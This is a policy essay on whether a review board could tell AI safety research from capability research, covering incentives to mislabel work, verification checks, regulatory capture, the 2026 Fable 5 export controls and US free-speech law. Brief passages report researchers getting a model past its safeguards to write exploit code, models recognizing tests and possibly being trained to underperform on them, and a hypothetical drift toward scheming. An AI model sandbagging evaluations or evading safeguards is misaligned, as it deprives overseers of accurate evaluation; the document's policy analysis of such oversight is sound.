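The newer studies give less reason to think that more capable models will also be safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. This makes the board's job a little easier, because work on these problems is less likely to be capability research presented as safety work.

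### Soares's argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organization behind the draft treaty, thinks the two kinds of research are inseparable for a deeper reason. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he argues that nobody can reliably direct a powerful AI system without understanding how it works. Today's systems are trained rather than designed, and Soares expects that anyone who could see inside one would find a mess of accidents and makeshift solutions. Understanding that mess well enough to direct the system would also reveal where it is inefficient and makes mistakes, and correcting those faults would make it more capable.

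Soares also predicts that the capability gains will come first, because it is easier to see that part of a system is inefficient than that the whole system is pursuing the wrong goal. Safety work would then always lag behind. A pause meant to give safety researchers more time could fail, since their discoveries would show others how to build the dangerous system. Soares concludes that humanity should stop developing more capable AI and look for another way to get the same benefits.

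Induction heads fit this prediction well. Their discovery helped produce a better model design within a year, and three years later Potts still had no clear safety success to report. But Potts chose examples to show that interpretability can improve models, and a list of interpretability papers that did not improve models would be much longer. One example shows that the problem Soares describes can happen, but not that it is common.

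Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that the Wright brothers learned to control an aircraft only after they had built gliders good enough to practice on. If AI is similar, some capability research must come before safety research can succeed, and stopping everything would stop both. Soares could reply that a glider crash killed at most the pilot. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether researchers can learn enough from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

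Soares doubts that officials could manage any arrangement between these extremes. Without a mature theory of how AI systems work, regulators would face one company whose model rarely says anything offensive, another whose tests found no deception, and a third with a plan to have AI systems watch each other. They would have no good way to tell which of these, if any, was a real solution. This is a stronger objection to a review board than the claim about side effects, because it applies even to research without side effects.

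### How large are the side effects?

The AI Futures Project is less pessimistic, but it expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. It therefore looks for ways to avoid relying on the distinction, chiefly by making companies publish their safety work. It also describes an alternative in which auditors check that the work really is safety research and estimate how much a company would gain by using any capability insights in its best models. The government would then adjust the required amount of safety research to account for those gains.

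In one of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, companies spend 70% of their compute on serving customers, 25% on safety research and 5% on capability research. The project assumes that the safety research advances capability as much as all the official capability research does, even though each unit of compute spent on safety has only a fifth of the effect.

The figure is only an assumption, but it shows why people who agree about individual projects can disagree about the overall risk. Safety researchers are a small minority today and aren't trying to make AI more powerful, so the capability gains their work produces as a side effect are probably a small share of total progress. That share rises as a government restricts deliberate capability research. Under a complete ban, these side effects would be the only progress left, and the board would have to consider projects that it could sensibly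 ignore now.

### Ranking instead of sorting

A board could rank projects by how much they would improve safety for each unit of capability they added, instead of putting every project into one of two categories. This follows from what Ren and colleagues call differential progress, meaning work that improves safety more than it improves everything else.

The board ranks projects by the ratio of expected safety benefit to expected capability side effect, both in rough units that reviewers agree on, and approves those above a cutoff. If one project has a benefit of 6 and a side effect of 1, and another has a benefit of 9 and a side effect of 9, the second would do more for safety. But the board could approve nine projects like the first for the same total side effect, with a combined benefit of 54.

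People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still use the same ranking. Someone who thinks it is decades away might set *k* at one half, and someone who expects it next year might set *k* at 5, but they could agree on the order. The order can also be right when the estimates are far off. If one project's ratio is 20 times another's, reviewers could misjudge each by a factor of four and still rank the two correctly.

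Ranking projects by the ratio of safety benefit to capability side effect also has weaknesses. Reviewers have no natural unit for measuring safety, and a project with almost no side effect would rank near the top even if it were nearly useless. A very beneficial project could also rank high despite a side effect too dangerous to allow whatever the benefit. A board would therefore need to set a minimum benefit and a maximum side effect as well as a cutoff for the ratio.

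The method is useful only if the ratios differ widely, and some evidence suggests they do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that improvements in capability and safety are only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safe behavior made agents much less vulnerable than increases in general capability would predict. If capability and safety were as inseparable as Soares fears, targeted training shouldn't have had such a distinct effect.

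### Four research areas

Making models harder to misuse, for example by resisting jailbreaks or removing knowledge useful for making weapons, comes near the top of the list. Better general models don't solve these problems, and they scored far worse on the weapons tests, so this work has a benefit that ordinary progress wouldn't supply. Training a model to refuse to help design a virus doesn't make it better at writing software. Good safeguards may let a company release a powerful model that it would otherwise have kept back, but other researchers learn little from this about building more capable systems.

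Interpretability probably comes next, with much less certainty. Most projects have little effect on capability, but an occasional one, like the work on induction heads, helps other people design better models. The safety benefit is also mostly still a hope. A board might favor studies that look for signs of deception in a finished model over studies of how models learn, but that wouldn't be a reliable guide, because the induction head work also began by examining existing models.

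Scalable oversight is harder to place. It means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check themselves. Ren and colleagues found that two tests used in this research, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations with capability of 78% and 89%. They argue that many of the methods are general improvements under a different name. Supporters answer that humans will have no other way to supervise systems that surpass them. If they are right, both *s* and *c* are very large. If monitoring software or lie detectors for AI could do the same job, as critics of the field suggest, *c* is still large but *s* is much smaller. Reviewers could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about the ranking by a factor of ten.

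Training models to follow instructions, which includes the checklist method, ranks near the bottom. It does improve safety, but the history of human feedback suggests that it also adds a lot of capability, and companies already have a strong commercial reason to do it. A strict board would probably not let the team use the method on the company's best model. A lenient board might, since instruction-following does more for safety than research that only makes models cheaper to train.

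The board couldn't just tell officials to follow this list, because projects in the same area can differ more than the areas do. "Adversarial robustness", for example, means withstanding inputs designed to make a model fail. Ren and colleagues found that an older test of it, based on tricky questions about language, had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while the jailbreak tests had correlations between −28% and −43%. An applicant could honestly describe work on either as adversarial robustness.

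A small experiment would be a better guide. The checklist team could train two copies of the same small model, one with the new method and one without it, and report how they differ on tests of safety and general ability. That would come much closer to measuring a side effect than a correlation across 26 different models does. The experiment still wouldn't show whether the method works differently on a larger model. It would also have missed the side effect of discovering induction heads, because that discovery changed no model's score until other researchers used the idea to build a new model.

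## Could reviewers detect capability work presented as safety work?

If a board exempts safety research or approves it faster, a company can gain by describing capability research as safety research. The board would struggle to prove that the description was false, because even honest researchers often can't say which kind of research a project is.

### When mislabeling pays

Let *B* be what a company gains by getting a capability project through as safety research, *q* the chance that the board discovers the mislabeling, and *F* the penalty if it does. A company that cares only about money comes out ahead whenever

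*B* > *q* × *F*

Suppose a training method is worth $500 million to the company and the board catches one mislabeled project in ten. The penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to deter the company. A fine of $1 million a day, the maximum in the Romney bill, would take almost 14 years to add up to that much. If the board caught half of the mislabeled projects, a penalty of just over $1 billion would be enough.

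Prison is a stronger threat, because the executives who made the decision would serve the sentence themselves. But under the Sanders and Casar bill, prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness, and a defendant whose project had some real safety benefit would have a plausible excuse.

Many companies would obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Presenting capability work as safety work is probably harder to deter than open defiance, since managers can tell themselves that the project really is safety research.

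### What the company knows

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have trouble telling safety work from capability work, partly because companies know much more than regulators do. A board that has only the application and the answers to its own questions may not learn why managers funded a project, which earlier experiments failed, what the method did to unreleased models or which product team is waiting for the results, all of which the company knows.

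In its application for the checklist method, the company might truthfully report that the small model now ignores fewer safety instructions, while knowing that the model also became much better at programming. A board could require applicants to submit every test result, which would help, but the company would still choose which tests to run.

The people who write the application may also be sincere. A safety team can believe in its project while the managers who fund it mainly want a better product. Interviewing the researchers would not reveal the managers' motive, because the researchers would be telling the truth as they saw it.

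### A Chinese tax cut for research

Nobody has measured mislabeling in AI research, but economists have measured something similar in corporate taxes. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a program that lowered a company's tax rate to 15% if it spent enough of its revenue on research and development. The ordinary rate was 33% for Chinese-owned companies until a 2008 reform, and 25% afterwards. To qualify after the reform, small companies had to spend 6% of sales on research, medium ones 4% and large ones 3%.

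The researchers had tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Companies clustered just above the threshold for their own size, but not at the thresholds for other sizes. Some had increased their research, while others seemed to have relabelled other costs as research. This was easy because Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, alongside business travel and office equipment. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the threshold. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify.

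Chen and colleagues used a model of companies' decisions to estimate that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabeled. They acknowledge that other expenses could also have dropped because companies shifted money into real research or began counting research they had previously overlooked. In their model, companies that relabeled some spending generally did more real research too. An exemption for AI safety research might likewise produce more of it, along with a good deal of work that is safety research only in name.

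These companies got away with relabeling even though each had to pass a special audit to enter the program and officials audited participants regularly afterwards. An auditor looking at one company may not be able to tell whether a business trip was for research. The economists could see the relabeling only as a pattern across thousands of companies.

There are too few frontier AI companies for that kind of statistical analysis, but a board could look for a similar pattern in each company's projects. If a company's declared safety research doubled after an exemption began, while its capability research on the same subjects shrank by the same amount, the board would have reason to investigate, though it still wouldn't know which projects were mislabeled.

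Companies could also have reached the threshold by understating their sales, but Chen and colleagues found no sign that they did. The tax authority had invoices from the companies' business partners, and managers wanted high sales because their superiors judged them on sales. Companies cheated mostly where officials had to rely on the company's own classification. An AI board could similarly trust a cloud provider's record of how much compute a project used more than the company's account of the project's purpose, but the exemption depends on the purpose.

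The model also suggests how to design an exemption. A larger tax cut attracted companies with stronger motives to relabel, so mislabeling in AI would probably be worst under a complete ban on capability research, when the safety label would be worth most. Checking fewer companies more thoroughly made relabeling more expensive. That would help an AI board, which would deal with only a few large developers. But Chen and colleagues assume that the risk of punishment depends on what share of a company's claimed research is false. If that holds for AI, a company with a large, genuine safety program could add a few mislabeled projects with relatively little risk of punishment.

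### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union used a real activity to conceal forbidden work on biological weapons, whereas the tax cheats exaggerated a real activity. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and production of biological weapons but permitted work for protective and other peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. Britain's draft would also have banned weapons research and set up verification. According to CISSM (2013), a security research center at the University of Maryland, the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions.

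At about the same time, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that secretly developed weapons for the military. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that new biology institutes did not look out of place because the country already had a large industry that used microbes to make drugs and food supplements. Biopreparat had 52 sites, and Davis (1999) says in *Nuclear blindness* that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them. A fairly small amount of legitimate research was enough to explain the buildings, equipment and staff.

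Ken Alibek, a former deputy director who defected in 1992, said the Soviet bioweapons program had a staff of about 40,000, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Officials said publicly that the institutes did civilian research, and more confidentially that they worked on defenses against biological attack. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 had the clearance to know that the work was offensive. Many others must have guessed, and one senior scientist later remarked that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

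Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected in 1989. By CISSM's count, the Soviet Union had cheated successfully for 18 years. British and American specialists first visited Biopreparat in January 1991, and their hosts continued to lie about what they saw there. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. A minister told the UK Parliament that British and American officials visited four more sites in October 1993 and January 1994, but Zilinskas says that Russia never kept its promise to open its military laboratories. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew the admission and said that all the research had been defensive, which the treaty allowed.

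An AI company would find it much harder to keep such a secret. It has no secret police, its employees can leave for a competitor, and a review board would presumably have the inspection powers that the treaty lacked. But the Soviet program had to hide large facilities with 20,000-liter fermenters, while mislabeled AI research would run on the same computers as the company's other work. Inspectors couldn't tell from the hardware whether the label was true.

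### The dataset that made a model smarter

A board can also miss capability work when nobody has clearly lied. A forum commenter who doubts that governments can slow progress in algorithms gave an imagined example. India's leading AI company publishes a paper on a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use, after the Indian regulator, known for leniency, has cleared the work. Academics then notice that the model also seems smarter, although its scores on standard tests have hardly changed, and suspect that the paper leaves out important details.

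They write to the American AI agency, which has 200 employees and many other complaints to handle, including some about biased models, persuasive models and an ocean computing center that is harming fish. By the time the agency makes any progress with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have apparently copied the method. Nobody wants a diplomatic dispute over the method because it seems harmless, and developers apply it to larger models. A month later, researchers report signs that models may be becoming more inclined to scheme against their users, possibly because of the method. The agency takes another month to reach the president, who is also dealing with a war and an environmental conference.

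The story is invented and partly satirical, so it doesn't show how often this would happen, and the commenter concedes that good AI assistants might make the agency more effective. But it illustrates a problem that better detection alone wouldn't solve. The academics spotted the gain fairly early, but they had only an impression that a model felt smarter, and no official would start an international dispute over that. By the time the evidence was strong enough to act on, several companies depended on the method. A board that waits for proof of mislabeling may therefore get it too late, but acting on impressions will punish many honest companies.

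### Checking what companies declare

Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, 12 of them for organizations that have declared themselves to the authorities. These checks can help inspectors find out whether a company is doing what it said it would. They can't settle whether a project counts as safety research, because Scher leaves open which research a government should forbid.

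#### Plans and code

Registered research plans give inspectors a dated description to compare with the work. If a team said it would test a model for deception and then spent most of its compute training a better one, the mismatch would be obvious. The main weakness is that nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to, so an accurate plan can still conceal a large gain in capability. Scher argues that, once registration is compulsory, any violation must come either from officials who misclassified a plan or from a company that bypassed the process. Mislabeling is partly both, because the company goes through the process but officials misclassify the plan after believing the company's description.

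Scher ranks AI review of a company's code highest among the checks on declared organizations. Such a review could reveal that a project registered as testing contains a new training algorithm. But even a competent reviewing system that nobody has tampered with could determine from the code only what a program does, not why someone wrote it. For the checklist method, the system would correctly report a new way of training general models, which the board already knew from the application.

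#### Auditors inside the company

Resident auditors could see more of the context. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company could attend meetings, talk to staff and follow a result after the project ended. If the team building the company's next model adopted every finding from a supposed safety project within days, a good auditor would probably notice. The AI Futures Project would give auditors about as much access as a trusted employee has.

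Finding enough people who can do this is difficult. A nuclear inspector can check many readings against a known safe range, but an AI auditor would have to judge unfamiliar research while the company ran thousands of experiments. Auditors who spend years with the same colleagues might also start to adopt their views. A cheaper option is to make companies keep detailed records and hand them over on request. Scher thinks companies would accept this more readily but that it would provide weaker evidence.

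#### Signed statements and whistleblowers

Scher also suggests that companies regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each declaring that no forbidden research is under way. American law already makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements cost little and make it harder for managers to claim ignorance later, but they work badly when few people know the truth. If inspectors had picked five of Vector's 4,200 employees at random, they would have had about a 3.5% chance of including any of the 30 with full clearance.

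Whistleblowers can come forward even if inspectors never question them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find secret projects.

A project is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody will is 26% with 30 people and 95% with 300. The Soviet program went undetected with far more people than that, so the chance that any one of them would talk must have been tiny. Fear of the state explains much of this, and a law that offered anonymity and rewards should make people considerably more likely to report.

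But an employee has to recognize wrongdoing before reporting it. A Biopreparat scientist who learned that the institute was making weapons could recognize the wrongdoing, but someone at an AI company may see only that a safety project has improved the product, which also happens in honest projects. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to be more useful for exposing clear lies, such as a second set of records or an internal message that discusses the false label, than projects with mixed motives.

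#### Tests for unexplained gains

Regulators could also test the models, which wouldn't require trusting what anyone says about the purpose of their research. If a law holds compute constant and forbids capability research, models should stop improving, and a sudden gain would suggest that someone had broken the rules.

The main weakness of using test results to look for unexplained capability gains is that researchers can't yet predict how capable a model should be, given what went into it. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, and a company might train its models to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested skills and by checking the company's research for signs of it. Scher concludes that test results can justify an investigation but can't prove a violation. If the law allows slow progress,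 a company can attribute a moderate improvement to permitted work.

#### Using several checks together

Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. If five checks each had a 20% chance of exposing a mislabeled project, and their failures were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one exposed it. The penalty needed to deter a company would fall from five times its expected gain with one check to about one and a half times with all five.

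However, the five checks wouldn't fail fully independently. A project that improves both safety and capability could pass all of them. The plan would be accurate, the code would match it, the auditor would see real safety work, the staff would have nothing to report, and the capability test would show only a gain that the company had never denied. The checks should work much better against companies that lie about their work than against those that exaggerate their safety motives.

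### Checking the large training runs

A mislabeled method is worth most to a company when it goes into a large model. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors check the code for training runs on monitored clusters for new methods relevant to frontier AI. This reduces the gain from mislabeling (*B* in the formula) instead of raising the chance of detection. A board might wrongly accept the checklist study as safety research, but inspectors would see the method when the company tried to use it in its best model.

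The review would be easier than judging purposes, because inspectors would ask whether a method was new, not why someone developed it. It would also catch the board's honest mistakes. But it would delay useful safety methods along with the rest unless officials made exceptions, which would give companies a reason to mislabel methods at this stage too.

A search for new training methods would also miss some kinds of progress, such as the dataset in the forum story, which involved no new algorithm. Scher suggests reviewing training data as well, but says that methods for proving which data a developer used need more research. Officials would also have to define which improvements in data are forbidden, and that could be as hard as defining safety research.

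### Work that nobody submits

All these checks depend on inspectors knowing that the organization exists. A team that expects a refusal may not apply, and its early experiments could be very hard to find. Eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations that Barnett catalogued, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. About half of the innovations needed no more than roughly 10²¹ operations in total, a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty would start to monitor a training run.

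Nine of the 36 innovations required almost no computation. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors could show that they worked without training a whole model. Some still required many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model's memory over many processors, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A limit on the number of chips would have affected that project even though a limit on total operations would not.

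These figures exclude failed experiments, but researchers with less compute would probably have used it more sparingly, so a hidden team could need less than the figures show.

Secret research may become easier to detect if experiments keep growing. Barnett found that the hardware behind new methods roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide than eight. A strict limit could interrupt the trend, though, by giving researchers a reason to look for ideas they could test on a small scale.

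A hidden team would also have to show that its method works on large models, and many methods don't. If the team tested it on a monitored cluster, inspectors could find the method in the training code. A government with a secret data center could avoid that check, and Scher considers such data centers the hardest problem for verification.

Automation could make secret projects harder to detect. Such a project currently needs skilled researchers, any of whom might report it. Once AI agents can do most of the work, it may need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors could monitor AI agents more closely than would be acceptable with human employees, but only on computers they already knew about.

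## Who would control the board, and would US courts allow it?

Inspectors will catch mislabeled research only if the people in charge want them to. A board with power over some of the most valuable research in the economy would face pressure from politicians, the companies it reviews and their competitors. American courts would also limit its powers, and would probably be more willing to let it license models than to let it keep research secret.

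### Companies, rivals and politicians

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because a company has a lot at stake in each decision and can pay people to argue its case full time, while members of the public may never hear about a decision that protected them. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, consider licensing particularly prone to capture. They cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will require licenses in health care.

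The physicians lobbied for regulation because a license requirement keeps competitors out. Guha and colleagues also cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.1 billion. Large AI companies could likewise afford staff to write research plans and contest refusals, while a new company with a better idea might run out of money waiting for approval. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023. He may well have been sincere, but a license requirement would also have protected OpenAI from new competitors.

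A board can also serve the interests of the government in power. An official who decides case by case under a vague standard can delay a disfavored company's work without admitting why.

Companies are more likely to capture a board that depends on their experts. On the rough figures used earlier, only 2,000 of 20,000 qualified reviewers would neither work for nor own shares in a company under review. A reviewer who has left a company may hope to return, and even a scrupulous one will tend to share former colleagues' views about which risks are serious. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, but no similar government workforce exists for AI.

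### What drug-style approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. Each strengthens the other, because companies must test the way the regulator wants if they hope to sell the product. The table lists the main conditions that make this work for drugs and how well AI models meet them. The last column extends the analysis to research.

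| Condition | Drugs | AI models | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to regulate | A specific molecule | A model that developers and customers can keep changing | An idea that a team can describe in several ways |
| Known organizations | Companies that register drugs and claim patents | A few large developers now, perhaps many later | Any team with a small server |
| Tests that measure the risk | Trials that look for well-understood harms | Tests that mostly cover harms somebody has imagined | Often only results from a smaller model |
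| Testing that outsiders can see | Hospitals, statisticians and funders take part | Companies do much of it privately | The test is often the research itself |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and doctors deal in approved products | Suppliers of computing power can notice large training runs | Small experiments are almost invisible |

The first condition matters because a drug regulator can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took the same molecule, whereas further training or new software around an AI model can change its risks, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. An unreleased model also poses more risk than a failed drug on a shelf, because a thief could copy the model.

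Testing is an even bigger problem. AI reviewers would lack the long record of side effects that drug reviewers rely on, and AI may cause harms that nobody has thought to list. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Approval with conditions also requires follow-up, which is weak even in drug regulation. Companies committed to 85 further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. An AI board that let a project continue on the promise of later safety tests would need a much better record of getting those tests done.

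Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI models may not exist yet, but could develop. For decades, American drug regulators could only act against products already on sale, until Congress let them veto new drugs. International competition doesn't always weaken standards, since European drug regulators moved towards the stricter American approach. But regulators can learn gradually only if early mistakes are survivable, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might be hard to recover from. AI research meets even fewer of the conditions than AI models do, so a research review board would start from a weaker position than an agency that licenses models.

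### An improvised review in June 2026

In 2026 the US government blocked access to two AI models without a law written for that purpose. Although the case concerned finished models rather than research, it is the best available evidence of how American officials might use a veto over AI when they have no settled procedure.

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21 but postponed it. The postponement reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to PBS, Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

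On June 2 he signed a narrower order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process in which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cybersecurity abilities. The order stated that it did not authorize compulsory licensing of new models.

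A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos went only to selected organizations for defensive security work. On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign person could access either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

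Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had persuaded Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code.

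If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a product over abilities that anyone could get elsewhere. But Anthropic was describing its own product, and the government published no assessment that outsiders could compare with the company's account. Amazon's position was also complicated, because it invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI models. Nothing suggests that Amazon's researchers acted in bad faith, but a board that relied on industry tips would regularly have to judge warnings from companies with a stake in the outcome.

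Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Commerce cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases, and reserved the right to bring the controls back. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could mean many different things.

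The settlement made each side more dependent on the other. Anthropic needs to stay on good terms with officials who can switch off its products. It has also promised the government earlier access to models, computing power for tests, and technical staff to work alongside official evaluators. The evaluators will therefore rely partly on the company they are evaluating. The pool of experts is also small. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the licensing article with Guha, is joining Anthropic as chief global affairs officer.

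Some people suspected a political motive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The public evidence doesn't show whether the motive was political, and the procedure made that harder to determine. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

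The legal basis was doubtful as well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether answering a question counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its code. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, but under the export rules, possible access to a technology does not normally count as releasing it.

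The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result a licensing system in disguise. It opposes FDA-style approval for AI but thought this was worse in some respects, because an agency set up by Congress would have to explain its decisions and hear appeals. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Formal review would probably have taken longer than 18 days, though. Officials moved so fast partly because they skipped the steps that would have let others check their reasoning.

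The controls could also have interrupted research, because they covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Dean Ball says in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier AI companies.

### Is one body enough for all of AI?

Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to licensing more broadly. AI is useful for almost everything, so its risks range from cyberattacks to biological weapons, and he doubts that a single body could understand them all. He expects that the AI industry and its opponents would both try to influence that body, and he thinks it would have too much power over such a basic technology. Ball would instead require companies to disclose more about the most serious risks and pay for more government testing. Under his proposal, private organizations such as METR would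 inspect companies and verify their safety claims.

For products, a government can answer part of this objection by dividing the work among existing agencies that know their own industries. Guha and colleagues note that the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. Research on general methods is harder to divide. The checklist method could be used in a hospital, a bank or a weapon, so no existing agency would be the obvious one to review it. A research board would therefore have the breadth that worries Ball, unless the law limited it to something like a few very large experiments.

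The argument for public authority is that without a board, company executives make these decisions, although most of the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say in the company. Anthropic held back an earlier version of Mythos because of its hacking ability, but that decision didn't bind any competitor with a similar model. Private inspectors could expose a false safety claim, but they couldn't stop the project. If a law gave them that power, they would be regulators whom voters couldn't remove, and companies would have a strong incentive to try to capture them too.

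A public board could still use Ball's inspectors to do the technical examination and publish their findings, while officials made the decision and defended it in court. That would give the board expertise while making its own staff less dependent on the companies, provided that the companies didn't choose or pay the inspectors.

### Free speech

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American courts would let the government license AI models or classify AI research so that scientists cannot publish it. The paper warns that such restrictions have legal weaknesses, even though Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty and would like courts to uphold them.

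The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the government tried to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, and lost. Mark and Scher explain that to win such a case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

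To classify AI research, the government would have to meet that test. A paper on a training method does damage only if somebody reads it, trains a model with it, and then loses control of the model or misuses it. A judge could accept that the final harm would be irreparable but still doubt that the paper would cause it directly or immediately. For nuclear secrets, the government could point to what atomic bombs had done. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives the government more evidence about AI than it had when Mark and Scher wrote, but not evidence that publishing a particular method would cause a catastrophe.

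Model weights are probably easier to regulate than the algorithms used to train them. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to share an encryption program he had written as an academic. A federal court agreed that his code was a form of speech, because people use code to explain ideas. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which researchers write and discuss, but probably not model weights, which are machine instructions that no person can read.

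Courts could allow licensing even if they decided that models were speech. A licensing system that restricts speech generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must justify each refusal. Courts are more lenient when a rule doesn't depend on the content of the speech. For example, they have let prosecutors charge an engineer with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions.

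Tests that check whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon are more vulnerable in court, because they depend on content. The government would have to show that the tests served a compelling interest and restricted little more than necessary. Mark and Scher find some encouragement in a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching terrorist organizations how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

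A review board would fall somewhere between these two policies. Running an experiment on a thousand chips looks more like conduct than speech, so requiring a permit for it should be easier to defend than banning people from describing the result. But the board would often want to restrict publication too, because a dangerous method can spread as soon as someone publishes it.

If courts treated the research as speech, the board would struggle to provide the safeguards. A ban on "significant" capability gains is hardly a clear standard, and a six-month queue is not a prompt decision. The burden of proof would be a bigger problem. Under drug-style approval, the applicant has to show that a product is safe, but a board subject to these rules would have to show that the research was dangerous. Reviewers can rarely predict results with much confidence, so the burden of proof would decide many cases,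 and a board designed to refuse doubtful projects might have to approve them.

### The board would need a new law

No American agency can now require approval for AI research in general. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear laws. A president might turn to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, but Mark and Scher consider that too risky because the law is meant to increase supplies, not restrict technology. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would avoid the problem by creating a department with explicit powers.

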